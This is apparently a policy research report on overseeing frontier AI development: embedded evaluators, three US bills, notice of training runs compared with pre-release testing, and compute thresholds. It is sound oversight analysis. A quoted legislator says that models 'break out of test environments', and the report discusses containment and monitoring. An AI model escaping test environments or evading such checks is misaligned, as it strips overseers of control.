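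Other critics doubt that the plan would slow anything down. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the waiting periods were "too fast" and would let companies get dangerously close to full self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, make the more basic objection that nobody can reliably tell what dangers a model will pose, so approving models case by case could give a dangerous project "a stamp of approval".

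Their objection is strongest against a risk assessment written before training, when the developer has only forecasts. It is weaker against repeated tests of partly trained models, because these measure abilities that already exist. Such tests can still miss a skill, as UK AISI's changing results for Mythos Preview show, but a series of them would at least let evaluators see a trend.

The same difficulty affects OpenAI's September proposal that developers prepare safety cases for training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. For a run that has not started, much of the argument would have to be about containment: which systems the model can reach, who is watching it and how quickly they can stop it. Outsiders could check those claims before training starts.

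Some people also trust Amodei less because of his record in Washington. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agreed with much of the essay but said that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, a draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than under existing law. In the essay, by contrast, Amodei opposes broad limits on state laws.

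### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's work with METR is the best available test of embedded evaluation. Amodei committed the company to it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). By mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

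Within weeks, after reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also thought that perhaps 80% of the speedup came from AI doing AI research, Freedom Bunker reports. Neither a training notice nor a pre-release test could have produced these estimates. An official who wanted to know how soon the next dangerous ability might appear would find them more useful than the size of one training run.

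The public and other researchers have to accept the estimate largely on trust. Freedom Bunker says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's staff had seen that evidence, so the redactions don't necessarily make the estimate wrong.

Trade secrets are the main reason for such limits. Evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter. It also treats details of training and computing power as commercial secrets.

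Embedded evaluators and training notices could complement each other. METR's staff can learn a great deal about risks but may be unable to publish how much computing power was used to train a model. A confidential notice gives a government that number without revealing much else. METR also doesn't work for any government, and the arrangement, as Reuters describes it, doesn't provide for sharing METR's private findings with officials, so they may learn of a danger only when METR publishes.

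Anthropic offers three levels of access.

| Level | What evaluators can do | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | Broader work with more information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third (METR) | Work with access like an employee's | Similar to the second level |

At the upper two levels, evaluators can say publicly that they disagree with a redaction, without revealing what it covers. This is useful because readers at least learn that a dispute exists. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is at the first level, so Anthropic can stop it from publishing.

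The evaluators depend on the company in other ways too. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and Reuters had reported earlier the same week that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic says evaluators must not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. That addresses the most obvious conflict, but evaluators who want to keep their access still have a reason not to upset the company. Mowshowitz, who praised the original commitment, thinks companies actually give evaluators less access than an employee has.

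Trained evaluators are also scarce. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell notes that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and methods that regulators have developed over decades. Six people who also design their own tests would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

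A government would run short of money first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, so a team of six at each would take 30 people. At an assumed $400,000 a year each in pay and overheads, they would cost $12 million a year, more than CAISI's whole budget of $10 million. That is little compared with what developers spend, and Congress could easily provide it. Finding 30 people with the right skills whom the companies had not already hired would take longer.

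### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three substantial bills on frontier AI that Congress had by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in when officials would learn of a new model.

| Bill | Who examines the model | Earliest likely warning to the government |
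|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | During development, and at the latest before internal deployment |
| FRONTIER Act (summary of the July version) | Licensed private organisations, for the largest developers | A report of catastrophic risk, which may come from internal use |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | When the developer seeks approval for release |

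Neither the comparison by Hashim and colleagues nor the summary of FRONTIER mentions a duty to tell the government about a planned training run. All three bills seem to rely on evaluators, reports or licences instead of the kind of advance notice BIS proposed in 2024.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to continuous checking. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published its outline on 19 November, and it is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Jacobs says that companies now write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

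Evaluators inside a company would probably hear of a large run while staff were planning it, even if no rule required formal notice. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or the inputs, such as training compute, that go into developing them. Officials could hardly enforce a limit on inputs without knowing about planned runs. In practice, SAFE might give the government earlier notice than its testing provisions suggest.

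The FRONTIER Act is less direct. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* says the bill covers a developer once it has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers would have to register, but the registry would list companies, not training runs.

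The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier who could access their records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development or internal use. This would give the government warnings from private evaluators, which METR's agreement with Anthropic does not do.

The duty to hire a verifier applies only to companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. Registration and reports on internal risk start at $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of spending. A well-funded start-up with almost no revenue would fall below both sets of thresholds, however large its model, so the government might first hear of that model through the report that every frontier developer must publish by the time of release.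 With a threshold based on training compute alone, the government would learn of the model earlier.

Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have stopped states from setting their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk, and was aimed at laws such as SB 53. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws, so California would keep receiving its summaries of internal risk.

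Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would give the government the firmest control over release, because a developer would need approval before releasing a model. But it appears to be the last of the three to address dangers that arise inside a company. A developer that never planned to release a model might have no reason to apply for approval.

All of these schemes need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology says of one proposed federal framework that a testing requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that because there are so few developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That favours SAFE's approach over the other two, provided Congress funds it.

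SAFE would also be slow to start. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028.

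## How many months of warning each signal gives

Advance notification gives a government much more warning than pre-release testing only if the stages between them are long. Developers and researchers have published enough dates to estimate how long those stages last for a few well-known models. Many dates are missing, especially for 2026 models, so the estimates for those models rest partly on assumptions.

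### The calculation

Warning before release is a sum of stages:

warning before release = notice before training starts + pre-training + post-training + time from first internal use to release

The warning time before internal use excludes the last term. The first term is negative if the notice arrives after training has begun. If the notice arrives on the first day of the 58-day run, the four terms are 0, 58, 14 and 42 days.

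A government that first learns of a model when its testers receive it gets only part of the last term.

### How long frontier training runs last

Epoch AI lists measured or estimated training times for well over a hundred notable models. Six used more than 10^25 operations, the European threshold. The last column below assumes each run kept a constant speed.

| Model | Published | Training compute (operations) | Training time | Day the run passed 10^25 |
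|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 95 days | 45 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0×10^25 | 100 days | 20 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1×10^25 | 104 days | 95 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8×10^25 | 92 days | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 89 days | 23 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 | 90 days | 3 |

The training times are similar and average 95 days. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 but trained for five fewer days, because its developer, xAI, had far more computing power. Some smaller models took longer. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute, trained for 180 days and used about a fifth as much computation as GPT-4. A government may therefore get more warning of a modest model from a developer with few chips than of a very powerful one from a rich company.

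Of the six models, only Grok 3 would have exceeded the US threshold of 10^26 operations, so the 2024 BIS proposal would not have covered the other five, including GPT-4.

The wording of the EU duty would have greatly affected when notice of Mistral Large was due. If the two-week notification period began only when the run passed 10^25 operations, the deadline would have been day 109, five days after training ended.

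The table stops in early 2025, and it is unclear how long the largest runs have lasted since. Epoch AI expects frontier training time, which it has growing 1.4-fold a year, to reach an economic limit of 8.6 months around May 2027. Extrapolating back from that limit gives roughly six months for a model published in April 2026. But the same method gives about four months for Grok 3, which took three. Training time did not grow across the six models in the table, which span two years, so 95 days is probably a better guess for a recent run, though a weak one.

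The limit reflects what a developer loses by starting earlier, with older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, the effective computing from a run of *L* years is proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is highest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that training methods become about 3 times as efficient each year and that computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35. That gives:

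*g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, so *L* ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The estimated optimal length of a training run depends heavily on what the model includes. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*, an earlier version of the analysis, estimated about 3.55 years when it included only hardware improvement, and 9.1 months when it also included growth in training budgets.

If methods improved sixfold each year, the upper end of Epoch AI's interval, the best length for a training run would fall to about 5.7 months. Pre-training is therefore unlikely to give more than six to nine months of warning, and it has usually given about three.

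### From the end of training to release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. Stix and colleagues write that the model was available inside the company for six months before release. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the same six months as a period of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. Both descriptions can be true, since researchers have to use a model to study it, but the second does not show how many other employees had access.

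Anthropic moved faster with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general abilities, so the company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting employees use the first early version widely on 24 February 2026. It announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April.

The period of internal use before release was thus about six months for GPT-4 and six weeks for Mythos Preview. This may reflect a trend towards faster releases, but the two models came from different companies, and Mythos Preview went only to selected partners. Stix and colleagues also cite a much longer delay for Voice Engine, a speech model that OpenAI finished in late 2022 and made publicly available in early 2024. These few cases differ too much to establish a typical delay.

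Outside testers usually get only a small part of this period. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects their access dates from public reports, relying mostly on an AI model's research with spot checks. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025, and began testing Claude Opus 4.5 eleven days before its launch that November. It had three working days for Opus 4.6. METR, a nongovernmental tester, had the longest recent period, receiving GPT-5 four weeks before release.

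The running example gives testers 28 days before release, which is generous by recent standards and about the same as the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. For models whose testing dates are unknown, 7 to 28 days is a reasonable estimate.

Governments may sometimes see a model sooner. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that CAISI and AISI had access to its systems at various stages of development. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI has testing agreements with five large US developers and had run more than 40 evaluations by the time it announced the latest of these agreements. Only some of those evaluations covered unreleased models.

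The White House's unpublished framework might contain a fixed timetable, but the administration declined to give key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Calendars for five models

GPT-4 has the most complete timeline. If its training ended in mid-August 2022 and lasted the 95 days given by Epoch AI, it started around 12 May.

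Nobody outside the companies knows when pre-training began for the four models from 2026. The dates below are estimates based on an assumed 95 days of pre-training and two weeks of post-training before employees first used the model. Only Mythos Preview has a stated date for internal use, so the estimates for the other three also rely on an assumed 42 days between that first use and release outside the company.

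| Model | Pre-training starts | Pre-training ends | First internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 May 2022 (estimated) | 15 August 2022 (month stated, day estimated) | 15 September 2022 (estimated from the six months) | 15 March 2023 (Epoch AI's date) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 November 2025 (estimated) | 10 February 2026 (estimated) | 24 February 2026 (stated) | 7 April 2026, partners only (stated) |
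| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 January 2026 (estimated) | 1 May 2026 (estimated) | 15 May 2026 (estimated) | 26 June 2026, partners; 9 July, general (stated) |
| Kimi K3 | 15 February 2026 (estimated) | 21 May 2026 (estimated) | 4 June 2026 (estimated) | 16 July 2026, hosted; 27 July, weights (stated) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 April 2026 (estimated) | 9 July 2026 (estimated) | 23 July 2026 (estimated) | 3 September 2026 (reported) |

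The dates for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July when the limited release ended. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" before the preview looking for weaknesses in the safeguards, so a six-week gap is plausible. METR (2026) tested both the final version and one without the usual safeguards, and published its evaluation on the day of the preview, so OpenAI had finished the model at least somewhat earlier.

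Astra's estimated date for internal use is also consistent with OpenAI's statement on 7 August that it had paused internal work with the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. Employees were therefore using the model at least 27 days before release.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Customers could use it on hosted servers from 16 July and download the weights eleven days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of open-weight releases. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run the model, so many people who could download it could not run it straight away. The date the weights were published still matters more to a government, because publication is irreversible.

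### The warning from each signal

The proposed BIS rule and the EU duty both depend on when a developer settles its plans, and developers do not publish that date either. A fair comparison must use the same date for both. The ranges below therefore cover two cases, in which the developer settles its plans either 60 or 180 days before training.

Under the BIS rule, the government learns of a training run at the first quarterly reporting date after the plan is settled. On the early reading of the EU duty, the Commission learns of it two weeks after the plan is settled. On the late reading, it does so two weeks after the run passes 10^25 operations. In the table, the 2026 models are assumed to have passed that threshold on their first day of training.

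Each cell gives the days of warning before release, with the days before internal use in brackets. "Release" means general release for GPT-5.6 Sol and publication of the weights for Kimi K3.

| Model | Proposed BIS rule (hypothetical) | EU duty, early reading | EU duty, late reading | Start of government testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None, below 10^26 | 353–473 (172–292), hypothetical | 248 (67), hypothetical | None, no testing institute existed |
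| Claude Mythos Preview | 174–266 (132–224) | 197–234 (155–192) | 137 (95) | About 7–28 (0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 175–267 (120–212) | 210–327 (155–272) | 150 (95) | About 20–41 (0) |
| Kimi K3 | None, outside the rule | 208–328 (155–275) | 148 (95) | At most 11 (0) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 141–323 (99–281) | 197–317 (155–275) | 137 (95) | About 7–28 (0) |

For the 2026 models, the BIS rule would have given roughly five to eleven months of warning before release where it applied. The EU duty gives six and a half to eleven months on the early reading and four and a half to five on the late one. Government testing gives one to six weeks. The late reading still gives about three months of warning before internal use, while testing probably gives none.

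All the BIS figures are hypothetical because the rule never took effect. The EU figures for GPT-4 are hypothetical too, because OpenAI released it more than two years before the duty began. The EU duty was in force when the four newer models were in training, and it applied to them if their developers planned to offer them in Europe and their training passed the threshold. But the figures show when notices would have been due, not when the Commission received any. All the notices would have been due before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers who notify it late.

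The 2026 rows look alike largely because they share the same assumptions, so they should not be read as four independent measurements.

The upper EU figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the others because the law was new. If Anthropic had settled its plan 180 days before training, in May 2025, it would not yet have had a duty to notify. Under the transitional rule, notice would have been due on 16 August 2025, 234 days before the model's release.

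With the shorter planning period, the EU duty gives more warning than the BIS rule in every case where both apply. BIS's quarterly reporting dates also make its warning times rather erratic. If OpenAI had settled its plan for Astra on 7 October 2025, it would have reported the plan eight days later, 323 days before release. If it had settled the plan on 4 February 2026, the next report would have been due on 15 April, ten days after training began. Postponing a run after the notice is sent increases the warning, so Anthropic's recent delay of at least six weeks would add at least that much.

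The testing figures are the least certain. UK AISI tested Astra before its public release, according to a government spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, but the date testing began is not public. The range for GPT-5.6 Sol is the 13 days of limited release plus an assumed 7 to 28 days before it. If officials only heard a presentation about the model before the limited release, the true figure would be lower.

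A government may have tested Kimi K3 quickly without being among its first users. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of the model's cyber abilities. UK AISI's website lists the assessment below an item dated 23 July, so if the list runs from newest to oldest, the institutes finished before Moonshot released the weights. They could have started on 16 July with the same hosted access as any customer, which would have given them up to eleven days of warning. The BIS rule would have given no warning of this model, assuming Moonshot trained it in China on its own chips.

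GPT-4 has longer warning times because OpenAI waited so long to release it. On the late reading of the EU duty, the Commission would have received notice 59 days into training, about eight months before release but only 67 days before internal use. An official worried about theft or misuse by employees would therefore have gained little from OpenAI's long wait.

### Several releases from one training run

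These figures assume that every release has its own pre-training run, but a developer can also train a released model further and publish the result as an update, or release smaller models trained to imitate it. The BIS proposal and the EU duty both centre on training runs, so neither guarantees a separate notice for each release.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model and came out on the same day, so one notice of the training run would have given the same number of months of warning for both releases.

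Anthropic kept the name Mythos Preview for the newer version that UK AISI tested in May, and Article 52 does not seem to require a second notice after further training. The Commission could therefore have known about the run for months without learning that a stronger version was coming.

Suppose the developer in the 58-day example notifies the Commission on 15 March 2027 and releases its first model on 23 June. It then adds a large round of reinforcement learning and releases a much stronger version on 15 December. The March notice is nine months old by then, but it contains no information about the December release. The first specific warning of that release is the start of testing, perhaps one to four weeks beforehand.

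The BIS proposal would have handled this somewhat better, because its definition of training included reinforcement learning. A later round of training that used more than 10^26 operations would have needed its own report. A smaller round could have gone unreported, even if it changed the model's abilities considerably.

Developers may also keep the original model private. In *AI Researchers' Views*, half of the 20 participants who clearly answered the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and 20% expected public deployment. One participant predicted that companies would train a large base model, keep it private because it was costly to run and others might copy it, and distil it into cheaper products. Each product could then have a different release date, long after the single notice of the original training run.

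Open-weight developers already release models in groups. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 with six smaller distillations, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes. The smaller models need much less hardware, so they may reach users who could not run the main one. The study recommends recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when a hosted version is available, when its weights are available, and when particular users can run it. A government cannot learn any of these dates from a notice of training.

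Testing can cover each release separately, but only if developers submit each one. Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro. If Mythos 5.1 was a further-trained version of Mythos 5, as its name suggests, the EU probably received no new notice of it either.

### What happens when releases come faster

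Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Mythos Preview on 7 April and Fable 5 on 9 June. The gaps were 73, 61 and 63 days. OpenAI began releasing Astra 69 days after it previewed GPT-5.6 Sol.

The assumed calendar for Mythos Preview has 151 days between the start of pre-training and release. On that schedule, a company that releases a new model every two months must work on at least two models at once. Otherwise, several releases share a pre-training run, or runs have become much shorter. The explanation is probably some mixture of these, but developers do not publish enough to tell how much of each.

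If training runs overlap, a government with advance notice may hear about the next model before the current one is released. Officials would still get several months of warning for each model, but would have to follow several models at once. If several releases come from the same training run, many would come without any notice. If the runs are shorter, officials would get less warning each time.

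A hypothetical developer that halves each stage would pre-train for 48 days, post-train for seven and use the model internally for 21 before release, a total of 76 days. On the late reading of the EU duty, warning before release would fall by more than half, from 137 days to 62, because the two-week deadline stays the same.

Quarterly reports would give the least warning. If the developer settled its plan on 20 April and started training on 28 April, it could release the model on 13 July, two days before its next report to BIS was due. By then, its employees would have been using the model for three weeks.

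Faster releases would also give testers less time. The 20 business days suggested in the EU's Code would not fit between the end of post-training and release, so testers would have to start with an unfinished version, which the developer might change after they had tested it.

### The assumption that matters most

For a release with its own pre-training run, two assumptions affect the warning about equally. On the early reading of the EU duty, settling the plan 180 days before training instead of 60 adds 120 days of warning. Lengthening pre-training from the running example's 58 days to the six months implied by Epoch AI's trend adds about 124 days. On the late reading, only the length of pre-training matters, and the longer run increases Astra's warning before release from 100 days to 224.

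The assumption that each release has its own training run matters more than either of these. If Astra grew out of a run that OpenAI had already reported, the 137 to 317 days of warning from a new EU notice would disappear. The first news specific to Astra would then have come from voluntary contact with OpenAI or from testing, perhaps one to four weeks before release and after employees had begun using it. OpenAI calls GPT-5.6 "a new family" and Anthropic calls the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "a new large language model", but neither phrase establishes that the company restarted pre-training from scratch.

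## What a model's training compute says about its abilities

An early notice can give the size of a training run, but the danger depends on what the finished model can do. Suppose a developer reports only the 1.0×10^27 operations from the running example. An official can work out that the run is about 48 times the size of GPT-4's and that few companies could pay for it. *Training Compute Thresholds* put the computing cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million in 2024, so this run, which is a hundred times larger, would cost about $700 million at the same prices.

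The official can also expect the model to have strong general abilities, but cannot tell from the compute figure whether it will be good at hacking or biology, or even whether it will produce text or video. Three of the 33 models that Epoch AI lists above 10^25 operations generate video.

### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for using compute in regulation. They argue that regulators need an easy way to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, and that compute is the best one available, even though they call it "a very crude proxy for risk".

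The argument has three steps. Training a model with more compute generally lowers its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models pose more risk, because they can help with worse kinds of misuse and more people come to rely on them.

Researchers have measured the link between compute and loss most carefully. They often describe it with a scaling law of this form:

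loss ≈ *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

Researchers model a system's error as *E* + *a*/*C*^*b*, where *C* is training compute, *E* is the error that no amount of training removes, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to smaller runs. If *b* is 0.15, ten times more compute removes about 30% of the error above *E*. The improvement is smooth, so developers can use small runs to plan large ones.

The other two links are weaker. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. For example, if each of the three links had a correlation of 0.9 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the overall correlation would be 0.9³, or about 0.73. That would be good enough for choosing which models to examine, but it would be a poor reason to ban one.

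Compute is a practical measure because it is known early and a threshold based on it exempts most small developers. The company supplying the chips can also check it without seeing the model's design or data, and a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model.

Heim and Koessler compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators have a reason to examine a platform that large, even though its size does not prove that it does any harm.

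They also suggest that the strictness of each duty should match the quality of the evidence behind it, so a crude measure like compute should trigger light duties, such as notification, while stricter ones should depend on tests of the model. On this view, the size of a run is enough reason to question a developer but rarely enough to decide which safeguards the developer must keep. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise says that lawmakers use compute mainly because it easily, "albeit imperfectly", identifies potentially dangerous systems in advance.

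### How closely ability follows compute

Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for abilities because it is linked to benchmark scores. When a developer discloses too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI uses that link to estimate a model's compute from its scores. To check the method, its researchers left out models whose compute they already knew, then estimated that compute from the scores alone.

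| Model left out | Known compute (operations) | Estimate from scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, smallest | 7.2×10^23 | 3.5×10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Llama 3, middle size | 6.3×10^24 | 2.0×10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
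| Llama 3 405B, left out alone | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 405B, left out with the rest of its family | 3.8×10^25 | 4.6×10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest model in the table used about 53 times as much compute as the smallest, so an error of that size still allows a rough ranking, but it is too large for judging models near a threshold. The middle-sized Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 72B both used less than 10^25 operations but had scores typical of models above that level.

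This is a small sample of language models, and Epoch AI tuned the method to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may relate to training compute differently. Many of the strongest models are now reasoning models, so the correlation is best documented for a type of model that is no longer at the frontier.

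Epoch AI's longer list of 33 models also cannot establish whether training compute predicts performance. Epoch AI rates only nine of its compute estimates for these models as high-precision, and it inferred many of the others partly from how well the models performed, so using those as evidence would be circular.

### Stronger models from smaller runs

Epoch AI also found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. Officials who knew only the size of each run would have wrongly expected the older model to be stronger.

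Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold. Part of that spread probably comes from what each estimate counts, since a later developer can improve the training method, use better data, and train on a stronger model's answers. The table shows what different rates would mean for a fixed threshold, starting from GPT-4's 2.1×10^25 operations.

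| Yearly efficiency gain | Time for the compute needed to fall tenfold | Time until a model as able as GPT-4 needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 8 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 5 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2 months |

Even at the slowest rate of efficiency improvement, developers could have trained a model with GPT-4's abilities using less compute than the European threshold within a year of GPT-4's release. Heim and Koessler expected the relation between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. That is reasonable if efficiency triples each year, but if it grows 60-fold each year, a threshold could be badly out of date before a legislature finishes debating it.

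Post-training makes training compute an even less reliable guide to a model's abilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If that held for the largest K2-Horizon model, which was trained with 2.1×10^24 operations, it could match a model trained with roughly 1×10^25 to 4×10^25 operations but without those techniques.

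Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. That advice is now outdated because developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning. The EU's rule of adding together the compute from each stage suits current practice better, but it still misses techniques that greatly improve a model with little compute.

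Distillation can likewise produce a capable model from a modest training run. Small models can also be reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, probably each took less than 10^25 operations to train.

Users can increase a model's ability further by letting it compute for longer on each task, as UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview showed. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* points out that the amount of training compute equivalent to this extra compute could vary from task to task. A developer therefore could not account for it in a notice by adding a fixed amount to the training compute.

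In 2024, AI researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged the purpose of thresholds, which the laws mostly use to trigger scrutiny. Later evidence, most clearly GPT-5, has strengthened her criticism of using compute to rank models.

Training compute is still useful as a first filter. Developers still use enormous runs for their leading models, so a notice of 10^27 operations remains a good reason to pay attention. However, a small run is now much weaker evidence that a model is harmless. The errors of a notification rule are therefore mostly failures to flag dangerous models trained below the threshold. Unnecessary notices about harmless models are a smaller problem, since each takes an official about an hour to read.

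### How many notices each threshold would produce

A threshold also has to produce a number of notices that officials can handle. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 operations runs to mid-2025. Sorted by the year in which developers released them (or, for Llama 4 Behemoth, previewed it), they give these totals:

| Year | Models above 10^25 | Of these, with an estimate above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
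| 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | 17 | 0 |
| 2025, to about mid-year | 12 | 2 |

The two models above 10^26 are Grok 3, at 4.6×10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5×10^26. The figure for Grok 3 is higher than the 3.5×10^26 in Epoch AI's data on training times, but both are well above the threshold. Several other models have no numerical estimate, so more than two could be above 10^26. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25, though it cannot confidently rule out that they are above it.

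The European threshold would thus have produced about two notices a month in early 2025 if every developer had planned to sell in the EU. The American threshold might have produced two in half a year. The list leaves out variants built on the same base model, as the EU's rule largely does. It covers 33 models from 12 developers, and 19 of the models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Newer totals are hard to find, but Bertuzzi says the number was still rising quickly in April 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. There were 33 in mid-2025, so the forecast implies an average of 20 to 78 new ones a year.

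A small office could read 78 short notices a year, but testing 78 models would be much harder. CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations in total when it announced its latest testing agreements. A threshold of 10^25 may therefore be reasonable for notification but far too low for compulsory government tests, unless officials use the notices to decide which models to test.

### David Sacks and the threshold of 10^25

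On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he said it was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Rules meant for the most advanced systems would then also apply to smaller firms and independent developers, and established companies could absorb the costs more easily than their rivals.

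Sacks was probably referring to Anthropic's draft federal bill. Amodei had published his essay earlier that day, but it offers an early outline of legislation, whereas the draft bill had been circulating since at least October. Sacks had already attacked the bill in a post on 17 October, asking whether 10^25 was still the frontier. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

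The rules proposed in Anthropic's June policy framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's summary. A start-up below both amounts would be exempt however large its model.

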